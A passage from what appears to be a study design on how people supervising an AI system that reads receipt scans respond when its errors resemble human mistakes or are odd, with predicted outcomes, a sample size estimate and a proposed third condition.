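| Scans opened over the four weeks | Fall further with the human-like system | Shift towards forms that are hard to read |
| Errors caught over the four weeks | Fewer with the human-like system | More for the same number of scans opened |
| Final error | Fewer people catch it with the human-like system | At least as many people catch it |
| Use of the odd system | People keep using and checking it | More people turn it off |

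Each person would encounter the final error only once, so the researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 35% in the share who catch it.

A third group could use a system whose mistakes are odd but easy to learn, such as misreading anything written in green ink. Anthis and colleagues propose a similar comparison, which would vary how noticeable the error pattern is independently of task difficulty. If the third group did as well as the group whose system made human-like mistakes, developers could make failures predictable without giving models human blind spots.

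The two groups might also open the same number of scans and catch the final error equally often, while the group with the human-like system catches fewer of the earlier errors. That would suggest that its supervisors were just as attentive but shared the system's blind spots. Reminders to check would then not help, and supervisors would need a different source of evidence, such as the amount on the employee's card statement.
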